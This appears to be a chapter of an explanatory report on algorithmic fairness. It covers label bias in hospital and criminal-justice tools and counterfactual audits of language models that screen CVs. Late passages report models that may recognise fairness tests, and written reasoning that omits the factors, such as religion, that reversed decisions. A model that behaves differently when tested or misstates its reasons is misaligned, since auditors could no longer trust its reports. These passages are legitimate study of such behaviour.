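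A committee could reasonably rank applicants by how much they would gain. The case against the fairness conditions would still hold, because the first theorem applies whenever members agree on how to rank applicants within groups, and the second does not depend on the college's goals. The committee would still have a better option than the lottery, though a different one. The objection is stronger if members disagree about the ranking within groups, because they might then all dislike the lottery without agreeing on a replacement.

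### Measuring unfairness without enforcing equality

A college could use a causal criterion to find problems without requiring its admissions policy to satisfy that criterion. For example, it could calculate how much of an admissions gap comes from unequal schooling, then pay for tutoring and leave its cut-offs unchanged. Neither theorem counts against this, because both concern only policies that satisfy a condition exactly.

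Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect their criticism to apply to approximate conditions as well, but even a modest tolerance can avoid the lottery. Suppose the invented lender accepts a difference of up to 15 percentage points between a person's chance of approval and the chance they would have had in the other group. It could then treat the four kinds of applicants quite differently:

| | West | East |
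|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 85% | 45% |
| Group 1 | 100% | 60% |

*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms* (Enouen, Sun and Liu, 2023) proposes measuring the effects of decisions instead of the effects of race. Its "no-worse-off" measure compares each group's graduation rate under the college's policy with the rate if the college did not exist. In Nilforoshan and colleagues' admissions example, many policies on the Pareto frontier satisfy it perfectly. An organisation can estimate these effects by making some decisions at random, so it does not need to imagine anyone as a member of another race. However, because the measure's baseline is a world without the college, it does not require the college to reduce existing inequalities.

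### Forbidding only some paths

Path-specific fairness can avoid the lottery, depending on which paths it forbids. If the college forbids only the direct arrow from race to the decision, the committee has to ignore race but may still use test scores. In the simulation, a single cut-off for everyone is on the Pareto frontier. Target-group applicants are slightly less likely to graduate than others with the same score, so a single cut-off is best for a committee that gives diversity a small weight (λ around 0.05).

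The college must again admit by lottery if it also forbids the path through opportunities and test score and requires fairness for every combination of race and score. If it instead required fairness only on average within broad categories of applicants, the second theorem would no longer apply. But if at least two such categories contained members of both groups, the first theorem implies that the policy would almost always be dominated. Forbidding the influence of unequal schooling on test scores therefore leads to worse policies in this model, although that influence is the main reason for going beyond blindness.

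## When the predicted outcome is itself a proxy

A model can ignore race, predict its label accurately and still be unfair if the label is a biased measure of what matters. The tests in earlier sections mostly examine a model's inputs or decisions, so they can miss this fault. A well-documented example is an algorithm that helps US hospitals decide which patients get extra care.

### A programme that ranked patients by cost

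Many US hospitals and insurers run high-risk care management programmes, which offer patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so commercial algorithms help choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. They had its inputs, label and scores, and the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

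The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race, to predict their total medical spending in the following year. If this score is above the 97th percentile, the hospital automatically selects the patient for the programme. If it is only above the 55th, the hospital asks the patient's doctor to consider enrolling them.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. People who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, so these counts can mislead, but laboratory results also showed a gap. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia.

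The algorithm was nearly unbiased with respect to cost, the outcome it was built to predict. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Black patients can be sicker than white patients with the same costs because the health system spends less on them than on equally sick white patients. They cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less when the specific conditions also match. They had less surgery and specialist care but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of cover cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other causes, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, mistrust of doctors and discrimination by them, but they cannot tell from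 their data how much each contributes.

In a causal graph, both need and race have arrows to cost:

Need → Cost ← Race

The hospital wants to know about need, but an accurate prediction of cost also reflects the arrow from race.

Cost was a conventional choice of label. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Interviews with 15 data scientists in education and health care, reported in *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, 2025), help explain such choices. The data scientists wanted a label that was valid, but also simple, easy to predict, usable elsewhere and cheap to obtain. If a candidate proved too hard to predict, they might swap it for another. Cost does well on most of these criteria, since every insurer already records it.

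### What happened when researchers changed the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same kinds of inputs, again without race, but gave each a different label. They then looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
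| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the predicted label from total cost to chronic conditions almost doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The new group accounted for less of the hospital's spending but more of its patients' illness. A hospital that mainly wanted to save money could still prefer the model that predicts cost, so choosing a label partly means deciding what the programme is for.

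The study also reports a simulated rise in the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation started with the original algorithm's selections and replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. These swaps relied on the conditions patients turned out to have that year, which could not have been known in advance. The 46.5% therefore shows the size of the problem, not the result a hospital could expect from retraining its model.

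The other figure, an 84% reduction in bias, came from work with the manufacturer. The company repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With a new label that combined predicted health and predicted cost, this excess fell to 7,758. The 84% describes how well scores matched illness in a test, not how many more Black patients entered a programme or whether anyone's health improved. Those outcomes would depend on what the company and its customers did next.

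Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The choice of label also affects whether making an algorithm fairer appears to make it less accurate. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) applied a statistical test to the same case. It found that a different algorithm could reduce the disparity without losing accuracy when accuracy meant predicting illness, but it could not establish this when accuracy meant predicting cost. A hospital that judged a new model by how well it predicted cost might therefore reject one that would improve care for sick patients.

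### Why tests of the inputs miss the fault

The hospital's algorithm passes the simplest test, blindness, because it does not use race. Past spending is a more suspicious input, because it reflects unequal access to care. But it almost certainly predicts future spending within each racial group too, so it would keep much of its usefulness after controlling for race. If a reviewer questioned the input, the company could correctly reply that few things predict cost better, but that justification relies on cost, the biased label.

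Demographic parity would make matters worse. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those the algorithm selected automatically, so equal selection rates would require the hospital to select fewer Black patients. Yet Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions, compared with 1.2 for white patients. Counterfactual fairness could have the same effect, because it implies demographic parity in simple causal graphs.

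Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, propose a criterion for the label instead. If the true outcome causes the recorded one, as illness causes spending, the label is unbiased when

Pr(recorded outcome | true outcome, A = 0) = Pr(recorded outcome | true outcome, A = 1)

For spending to serve as a proxy for sickness, race should not help predict spending among equally sick patients. Spending fails this condition because the causal model has an arrow from race to spending. Other labels come before the true outcome, such as a short-term test result that affects later health. The condition is then reversed, and race should not help predict later health among people with the same test result.

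Checking a model against a biased label can lead developers to make it less fair. Mhasawade and colleagues trained a model to predict patients' costs, using synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to imitate the hospital's records. When the model did not use race, white patients cost more than Black patients with the same score. A developer might see this as unfair to white patients and add race to the model. When the researchers did so, costs became nearly equal at the 55th percentile, but the gap in chronic conditions widened. The model had learned that Black patients cost less, so it lowered their scores.

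This check requires at least one unbiased measure of the true outcome. Mhasawade and colleagues treat the number of chronic conditions as unbiased, which is doubtful if some patients have undiagnosed illnesses. If Black patients are less likely to receive a diagnosis, the real gap in illness is larger than the measured gap.

Label bias also does more harm when the inputs reveal group membership. A cost model that used only the number of chronic conditions would give equally sick patients the same score, even if some had worse access to care. In experiments, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* found that label bias increased the gap in equalized odds more steeply when other features were strong proxies for the protected attribute. In two datasets with weak proxies, even the maximum label bias made no significant difference. Removing features correlated with the protected attribute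 can therefore reduce the harm even if the label stays biased.

### Arrest as a proxy for crime

Researchers in hospitals can compare cost with direct measurements of health, but courts have no direct measurements of crime. Many US courts use risk assessment tools to help decide whom to release before trial. The tools are supposed to estimate whether a person will reoffend, but their developers train and test them on whether police arrest the person again. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) blames the human decision to use rearrest this way, not the algorithm.

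Suppose police make an arrest for 1 in 10 drug offences by members of group 1, but only 1 in 20 of those by members of group 0. Two arrests then suggest about 20 offences by someone in group 1 and 40 by someone in group 0. A tool that counts arrests gives both people the same score, and an auditor who compares people with equal arrest records will find no bias.

In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the bias that such an audit misses. They used court records from Harris County, Texas, to calculate the scores that four tools in use would give to 10,000 people. None of the tools uses race. Black people scored between 0.5 and 2.8 percentage points higher than white people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest records.

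The researchers then used national surveys to estimate how often each type of offence leads to arrest for people of different ages, sexes and races. They divided arrests by these rates to estimate total offences. They distributed the offences missing from the arrest records at random among people in the same demographic group, giving more to those with more arrests. When they matched people on this partly simulated record, the gap grew to between about 4.5 and 11 points.

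The size of that gap is uncertain because many people do not report their crimes honestly in surveys, national arrest rates may not apply to one Texas county, and nobody knows how strongly past arrests predict undetected offences. The gap between Black and white people remained when the researchers varied their assumptions, but the results for Hispanic people were unstable.

The error can also run in the opposite direction. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, studied violent crimes with one victim and one offender that police recorded in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. Arrests were *less* common when the offender was Black:

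| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Much of the difference comes from where the offences took place. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, they made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, arrest rates for Black and white offenders were similar. Police may put less effort into crimes in Black neighbourhoods, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The figures leave out unreported crimes and don't show which arrests were wrongful.

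A tool trained on drug arrests may therefore overstate Black defendants' risk of reoffending relative to white defendants', while a tool trained on assault arrests may understate it. No single adjustment for race would correct both. The table also suggests that rearrest data greatly understate the risk that someone will commit rape, whatever their race.

### When an extra input makes predictions worse

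Developers often give a model every input they have, expecting it to ignore the useless ones. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that this can make the model worse at predicting the true outcome when the label is a proxy. They recommend dropping an input if, given the other inputs, its correlations with the proxy label and the true outcome have opposite signs.

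Their example is a tool that predicts crime from past arrests and, optionally, from how heavily police patrol a person's neighbourhood. Write Z for the level of policing, B₀ and B₁ for past and future criminal behaviour, and C₀ and C₁ for past and future arrests. The court sees Z and C₀. Suppose that

C₀ = 0.4Z + 0.4B₀ + noise

C₁ = 0.4Z + 0.4B₁ + noise

Every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. People's behaviour is fairly persistent, so B₀ and B₁ have a covariance of 0.4. The neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour.

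For normally distributed variables like these, the covariance of Z with any other variable V, given past arrests, is

Cov(V, Z | C₀) = Cov(V, Z) − Cov(V, C₀) × Cov(C₀, Z)

Future arrests have a covariance of 0.4 with policing and 0.224 with past arrests. The 0.224 is the sum of 0.4 × 0.4 from the shared neighbourhood and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 from persistent behaviour. The result is 0.4 − 0.224 × 0.4, or about +0.31.

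Future behaviour does not covary with policing, and its covariance with past arrests is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The result is 0 − 0.16 × 0.4 = −0.064.

The second result is negative because an arrest record of a given length probably reflects fewer offences in a heavily policed neighbourhood, where police catch a larger share of them. Someone from that neighbourhood is therefore less likely to offend in future than someone with an equally long record from a less policed one, but is more likely to be arrested. A model trained on arrests captures only the higher likelihood of arrest.

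The equations imply the following predictions and errors, where the error is the average squared difference from the actual value:

| Model trained on arrests | Prediction | Error for future arrests | Error for future behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past arrests only | 0.224C₀ | 0.950 | 0.978 |
| Past arrests and policing | 0.076C₀ + 0.370Z | 0.835 | 1.140 |
| Same guess for everyone | 0 | 1 | 1 |

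Adding the neighbourhood makes the model much better at predicting arrests, but it then predicts crime less accurately than a model that uses no information about the person. A developer who tests the model just on arrests would see only the improvement.

The proof explains why. Let Ŷ be the prediction that uses the extra input, Y the true outcome and X the other inputs. Adding the input changes the error for the true outcome by

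(increase in the variance of the predictions) − 2 × (average of Cov(Ŷ, Y | X))

An extra input can only spread the predictions out further. This reduces the error only if the predictions move far enough toward the true outcome. In the example, they move the wrong way, so both terms add to the error: 0.115 + 0.047 = 0.162.

The opposite-signs rule assumes that the prediction is linear in the extra input. Even if both correlations have the same sign, the input may do harm, because its link with the true outcome may be too weak to make up for the extra spread. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove that more inputs do not hurt, on average, if the proxy target differs from the true outcome only by independent noise. Errors in the label are therefore a reason to remove inputs only if they are systematic.

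The researchers tested the idea on the synthetic version of the hospital's data. They trained one model to predict future cost from 150 inputs, including current health, past spending, age, sex and race, and another to predict it from only the 128 inputs on current health. They then counted how many of the selected patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients, and more Black patients, however many places the programme had.

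A hospital could therefore get a fairer and more useful ranking without finding a new label. But the comparison probably overstates the benefit for the real algorithm, because the larger model used race, unlike the real one. Mhasawade and colleagues' experiment suggests that including race by itself makes a cost model's ranking less fair.

### When nobody can observe the true outcome

The hospital could check the smaller model against later illness, but a court cannot check a crime model against undetected crime. The court therefore cannot calculate the second correlation in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' rule. In the example, that correlation was negative because the equations include the assumption that neighbourhood does not affect behaviour.

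Suppose instead that neighbourhood does affect behaviour, perhaps because heavily policed areas have fewer jobs. Let Z raise behaviour by 0.4 per unit, and reduce its direct effect on arrests from 0.4 to 0.24. Policing still raises arrests by 0.4 in total, because 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.4. If the part of behaviour that neighbourhood does not explain has the same persistence as before, the court's data on policing and arrests will look exactly the same. But the right decision about the input is reversed:

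| | Neighbourhood does not affect behaviour | Neighbourhood affects behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of policing with future behaviour, given past arrests | −0.064 | +0.272 |
| Error for behaviour, past arrests only | 0.978 | 0.907 |
| Error for behaviour, past arrests and policing | 1.140 | 0.820 |

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues encountered the same problem with real records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county. Nobody had recorded future offending, so they had to simulate it. Adding location made the tool worse if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and record, and better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The researchers recommend testing a range of plausible assumptions or, where possible, measuring the true outcome for a small sample.

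Another option is to keep the input and model how the label goes wrong. A *measurement model* treats the true outcome as an unknown quantity and states how it produces the recorded one. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, recommend Bayesian versions, which combine the data with prior estimates from other research. In the original arrest example, such a model would ideally predict behaviour as

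0.190C₀ − 0.076Z

The model now counts policing in a person's favour, as it should when policing inflates their arrest record. The error for future behaviour is 0.970, slightly lower than when the developer drops the input. But the error for future arrests is 1.006, so a court that judged the model on arrests would conclude it was worse than guessing.

In Mikhaeil and colleagues' simulations of this example, their model had lower errors than either ordinary model, whatever the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour, but they had centred their prior estimates on the true values. Arrest data show only the total effect of policing on arrests, so other information is needed to separate behaviour from detection. When they supplied a wrong value for the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour, the model's errors again varied systematically by neighbourhood. They conclude that any prediction of crime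 from arrests depends on prior beliefs about crime.

The diabetes example is more promising because outside evidence is available. About 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. If 14% of both groups had diabetes, only 9.9% of uninsured people and 11.8% of insured people would have a diagnosis. A model trained on diagnoses would therefore recommend too few tests for both groups, especially for uninsured people.

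The measurement model assumes that uninsured people need more severe symptoms to be diagnosed. The researchers set the size of this difference using published figures, then checked the results against blood tests in a national health survey. The model's risk estimates closely matched the true rates in both groups. Overall accuracy rose only from 85.8% to 86.2%, but this was as accurate as a model trained directly on the blood tests. Removing insurance status from the ordinary model barely changed its overall accuracy.

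*Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) proposes separating the true outcome from reporting errors by using additional measurements that the bias does not affect. A hospital might use blood tests that every patient receives, but tests that doctors order only for some patients would bring back the problem of unequal access. Measurement models can also face the same legal obstacle as many causal repairs. If the label's errors depend on race, correcting them may require the model to use race, which Mikhaeil and colleagues warn could itself count as disparate treatment.

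## Counterfactual tests on language models that screen people

Most of the methods described so far assume that a model takes a fixed list of inputs. But a language model that rates CVs or loan applications reads free text, where a surname, a hobby or a turn of phrase can act as a proxy. Nobody can list every proxy in advance, so auditors usually change the text and check whether the output changes.

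In an *attribute-swap test*, the auditor writes two versions of an application that differ only in a marker of group membership, such as the name. The model receives each version separately, with the same instructions, and returns a score or a decision. The auditor repeats this for many applications and compares the average results.

### One CV in several versions

Suppose a Black woman applies for a job as an analyst. Her name is more common among Black Americans, and her CV lists a degree from Howard University, a historically Black university, and volunteer work for a society of Black engineers. Her cover letter has some features of African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. An invented model gives her 68 points out of 100, and the employer interviews applicants with at least 70. The auditor replaces one cue after another with a version that suggests a white applicant:

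| What the auditor changes | Score | What the latest change tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68 | |
| Name | 66 | The effect of the name alone |
| Name and university | 65 | The effect of the university, which may also suggest prestige |
| Name, university and society | 64 | The effect of the membership, which may also count as experience |
| All of these and the dialect | 74 | The effect of expressing the same content differently |
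| All of these, plus any grades and jobs that race affected | Unknown | Counterfactual fairness |

The name swap suggests that the model slightly favours Black applicants, but only the change of dialect produces an interview.

In a causal graph, race has arrows to the applicant's name, university, memberships, dialect and work history, and each of these has an arrow to the score. Swapping the name measures the direct effect of that one marker, with everything else held fixed. Counterfactual fairness also requires the auditor to use a causal model to estimate what the applicant's grades and jobs would have been if the applicant were of another race. Some philosophers doubt that the resulting profile would still describe the same person.

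A name swap that changes nothing does not prove that the model ignores race either, because the university and the society still reveal it.

### Name swaps since 2023

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models on pairs of invented candidates for about 6,000 real US job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, answering yes or no on whether to offer each candidate a phone interview.

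Across 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the white candidate in 953 and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no detectable gap for race or gender.

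Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the bias and then brought models closer to neutral. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and the evidence for the earlier bias comes from a single model.

The direction of bias can also depend on the task. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five somewhat older models estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each with male and female versions that had the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. A model that favours women for interviews could therefore still suggest paying them less.

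However, besides having different names and pronouns, the male versions contained words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic", to imitate how people often describe men and women. To separate the two influences, the researchers combined each set of names and pronouns with each set of descriptions in 300 CVs. Where names and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between about a third and three fifths of the gap and the descriptions for the rest, so an auditor who swapped only the name would have missed much of the difference.

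### Bias that appears in realistic settings

A model that shows little bias in a simple test can show more in a realistic one. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first gave models CVs with little context and told them not to discriminate. Interview rates barely differed by race or gender. The researchers then added a company's name, location and culture description, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. For one model, Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points.

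The details that mattered were hard to predict. Removing all phrases about diversity from Meta's company description left the gaps about the same size. Requiring three commercial models to reason in writing before deciding eliminated the racial gap, but the gap returned when the researchers also told the models to be highly selective.

Karvonen and Marks also added membership of a university's alumni network to anonymous CVs. The models favoured alumni of Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over alumni of Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white.

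Their remedy changes the model's internal calculations. As a language model reads text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on texts that suggest Black people and on similar texts that suggest white people, and average the activations for each group.
2. Use the difference between the two averages to find the direction, u, along which the groups differ.
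3. Find the midpoint, b, between the two groups along that direction.
4. Whenever the model reads an application, move its activations v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose texts about white people average 1 along this direction and texts about Black people average 5, so the midpoint is 3. Every application then moves to 3, including one that measured 4.6, so the model can no longer use this direction to tell the groups apart. The researchers did the same for gender and applied both changes throughout the model.

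The remaining gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The directions came from a separate set of invented scenarios, but they also reduced the gap between universities. This suggests the models had treated the universities partly as signs of race, not just of prestige.

The method amounts to a stronger form of blindness to race, because it also covers race that the model infers. However, it does not undo the effects of unequal schooling on an applicant's record. It also requires access to the model's internals, which employers that use a commercial model over the internet usually lack.

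### Recent models and the design of the audit

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The study used 12 profiles per field and gave each one 40 different names. The models rated profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, profiles with Black names received ratings only 0.047 points higher than those with white names.

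These results do not contradict Karvonen and Marks, because the prompts were short and lacked the details that had revealed the earlier gaps. The lending test also could not rule out a small penalty in rankings.

The models always declared a tie when they ranked four applications that were identical except for names from different racial groups. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties between names are not clear evidence that the models hide a preference when they recognise a test. The researchers therefore relied on a disguised version in which the candidates' qualifications varied too. In that version, being listed first improved a candidate's position by 0.11 places on average, at least as much as any racial difference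 they measured.

Audits that make a model choose between two equally good candidates can create the appearance of discrimination. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) compared nearly identical CVs. When the models had to choose one, they appeared to select minority candidates at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates. The disparity disappeared when the models could declare a tie. Without that option, they had mostly chosen whichever CV came first, because there was no real difference to judge.

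### Cues that remain without a name

Chen and Xiao also tested whether removing names and other explicit details hides an applicant's background. They wrote 620 CVs for jobs in Sydney, all listing English as the only language, and varied a short section on activities and interests. Nine models identified the intended ethnic or cultural background 76% of the time overall. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but for the subtlest cues, accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% across models.

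When the models scored the CVs against a job description, the average difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100. In Tschantz's terms, the text had the capacity to act as a proxy, but there was hardly any sign that the models used it as one. The cues also vary by country and characteristic. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports that gender was easy to recover from anonymised German CVs written by language models, but ethnicity was not.

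A small overall gap can result from larger effects that cancel out. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) generated about 61,000 CVs in which education, experience, names and locations followed US population statistics. They estimated how much of each score gap came through qualifications and how much through names and addresses, which they treated as proxies. In 6 of 120 tests, the overall effect was close to zero because direct and indirect effects had opposite signs.

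The researchers also report a direct effect in 49 of the 80 tests in which the CV did not state the protected attribute. This is odd, because a model can respond to an unstated attribute only through something else in the CV, and the analysis was supposed to count the name separately. The researchers merged small categories, so their "direct" effect may include the influence of individual names within a merged group.

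### Dialect

Dialect is a harder case than names because it runs through the whole text. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from linguistics in which people judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts that did not mention race, written in African American English or standard American English, and tested which jobs the models associated with the writer.

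The models were less likely to associate African American English with any job. They associated it least with jobs that require a degree, such as professor and psychologist, and most with jobs such as cook and guard. Training with human feedback had not removed the problem. When the researchers mentioned African Americans explicitly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated them most strongly with positive adjectives, but the adjectives both models associated most strongly with the dialect were all negative.

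Newer models still show the effect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one experiment they judged 15 short introductions, each written in both dialects, and in another they judged short biographies with different names:

| Change to the text | Average change in "hireable" judgements | Models with a change in this direction |
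|---|---|---|
| White name to Black name | +3.1 percentage points | 19 of 19 |
| Standard to African American English | −30.5 percentage points | 19 of 19 |

An auditor who changed only names would have concluded that all 19 models favoured Black applicants. Törnberg suggests that developers have focused on the kind of bias that is easiest to detect.

The size of the dialect effect may not carry over to real applications. Fifteen texts are a small sample. A real cover letter would probably contain fewer features of the dialect, and Hofmann and colleagues found that the models' stereotypes were stronger when a text contained more of them. Some employers would also argue that standard English is a job requirement and therefore a resolving variable. That argument is stronger for an editor than for a warehouse worker.

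Comparing texts side by side can make the bias worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. Each pair expressed the same meaning in the two dialects. For one model, DeepSeek-V3, the average effect of dialect was about 52% larger when it rated both tweets together.

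The researchers then trained another model to give both versions of a tweet the ratings it had originally given the standard English one. This reduced the difference for half of the 12 traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the differences grew for eight traits when it compared them side by side. Training a model to pass one form of the swap test therefore did not make it pass another, so an employer that ranks applicants against each other would have to test that task directly.

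### Whether written reasoning reveals the proxy

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but an employer who reads it may miss a proxy that affected the decision. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which changing the race or gender cue reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for such omissions automatically in seven models that made decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Their method has four steps:

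1. A language model reads a few applications and proposes factors that might influence the decision.
2. It writes versions of many applications with and without each factor.
3. The researchers count how often the factor reverses the tested model's decision in each direction.
4. They report a factor if its effect is statistically significant and the written reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the reversed decisions.

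Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion. It rejected one because of a high debt-to-income ratio, but approved the other because good credit outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in its reasoning for only 12.4% of the decisions that were reversed when the religion changed.

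The search also found factors that an auditor might not think to test. Two Gemma 3 models approved loan applications written in a formal tone 3.3 and 4.4 points more often than informal ones, without giving tone as a reason. Tone could act as a proxy for education, class or dialect. However, the automatically written versions of an application may sometimes have differed in more than the intended factor. A quality check had already rejected 42% of the proposed factors, partly for this reason.

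Models differ in how much their responses disclose. One factor related to race appeared in 6% of GPT-4.1's ordinary responses and 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's. But mentioning a factor does not prove that it affected the decision, and in loan cases Grok's responses often described applicants' backgrounds as irrelevant. A response can also cite a proxy, such as a university or a club, without naming the protected attribute. Readers may then miss the connection, as they did in the earlier experiment with women's colleges.

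Some systems first summarise a CV and then judge the summary. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reports that candidates' names affected the evaluative language in such summaries, and that this made later hiring judgements less stable. An employer that reads only the final model's reasoning would not see that the difference began in the summary.

### Auditing single decisions and comparing reasons

A rejected applicant needs to know whether a proxy affected her own case, not just the average. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a test for systems that score applicants. An auditor divides the inputs into legitimate qualifications and a set P of protected attributes and their proxies. The auditor then sets everything in P to the values of the advantaged group and scores the applicant again. The shift is

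Δ = s(x) − s(x with P neutralised)

where s is the score. Suppose an employer's threshold is 70 and its system deducts 6 points for attending a certain university. An applicant who scored 67 would have scored 73, so the test flags her rejection. Another applicant who scored 50 would have scored 56. The shift is −6 for both, but the university decided only the first case.

Barach tested the method on the Adult census data, treating a high income as success in a job application. The size of the shift scored 0.963 at identifying decisions that the protected inputs had reversed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Flagging people by group membership scored 0.672. If reviewers used the new method to choose 5% of the decisions to check, they would find 55% of the wrongly rejected applicants, compared with 6% if they chose by group.

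The accuracy figure is less impressive than it looks because a "reversed decision" is defined by the same two scores that produce the shift. An auditor who has both scores can check whether they fall on different sides of the threshold. The protected inputs also included sex and race themselves, so the experiment mainly shows that the method can detect their open use.

The result still depends on what the auditor puts in P. The test flags every refusal in the east if the invented lender's auditor includes the postcode, and none otherwise. Barach also found that correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the gap between groups, but not enough to meet the usual legal guideline, because the supposedly legitimate qualifications also correlated with group membership. The experiments did not cover language models. Applying the method to a cover letter would mean rewriting it, which could change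 more than the proxy.

Two applicants may receive the same decision for different reasons. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that approves a man because of his credit score and income, but approves a financially similar woman because of her employment history and collateral. Comparing approval rates would not reveal this difference.

The method matches each applicant with a real person from the other group who has the same recorded outcome and the most similar finances. It then uses *integrated gradients*, which calculate how much each feature moves a score away from that of a reference applicant. The reference has to be the same for both people. Suppose a man earns $60,000 and a woman $62,000, and the model gives every $1,000 one point. If each is compared with the average income for their own group, $50,000 for men and $55,000 for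 women, income contributes 10 points for him and 7 for her, although the model treats them identically. If both are compared with the men's average, income contributes 10 points for him and 12 for her, which correctly reflects her higher income.

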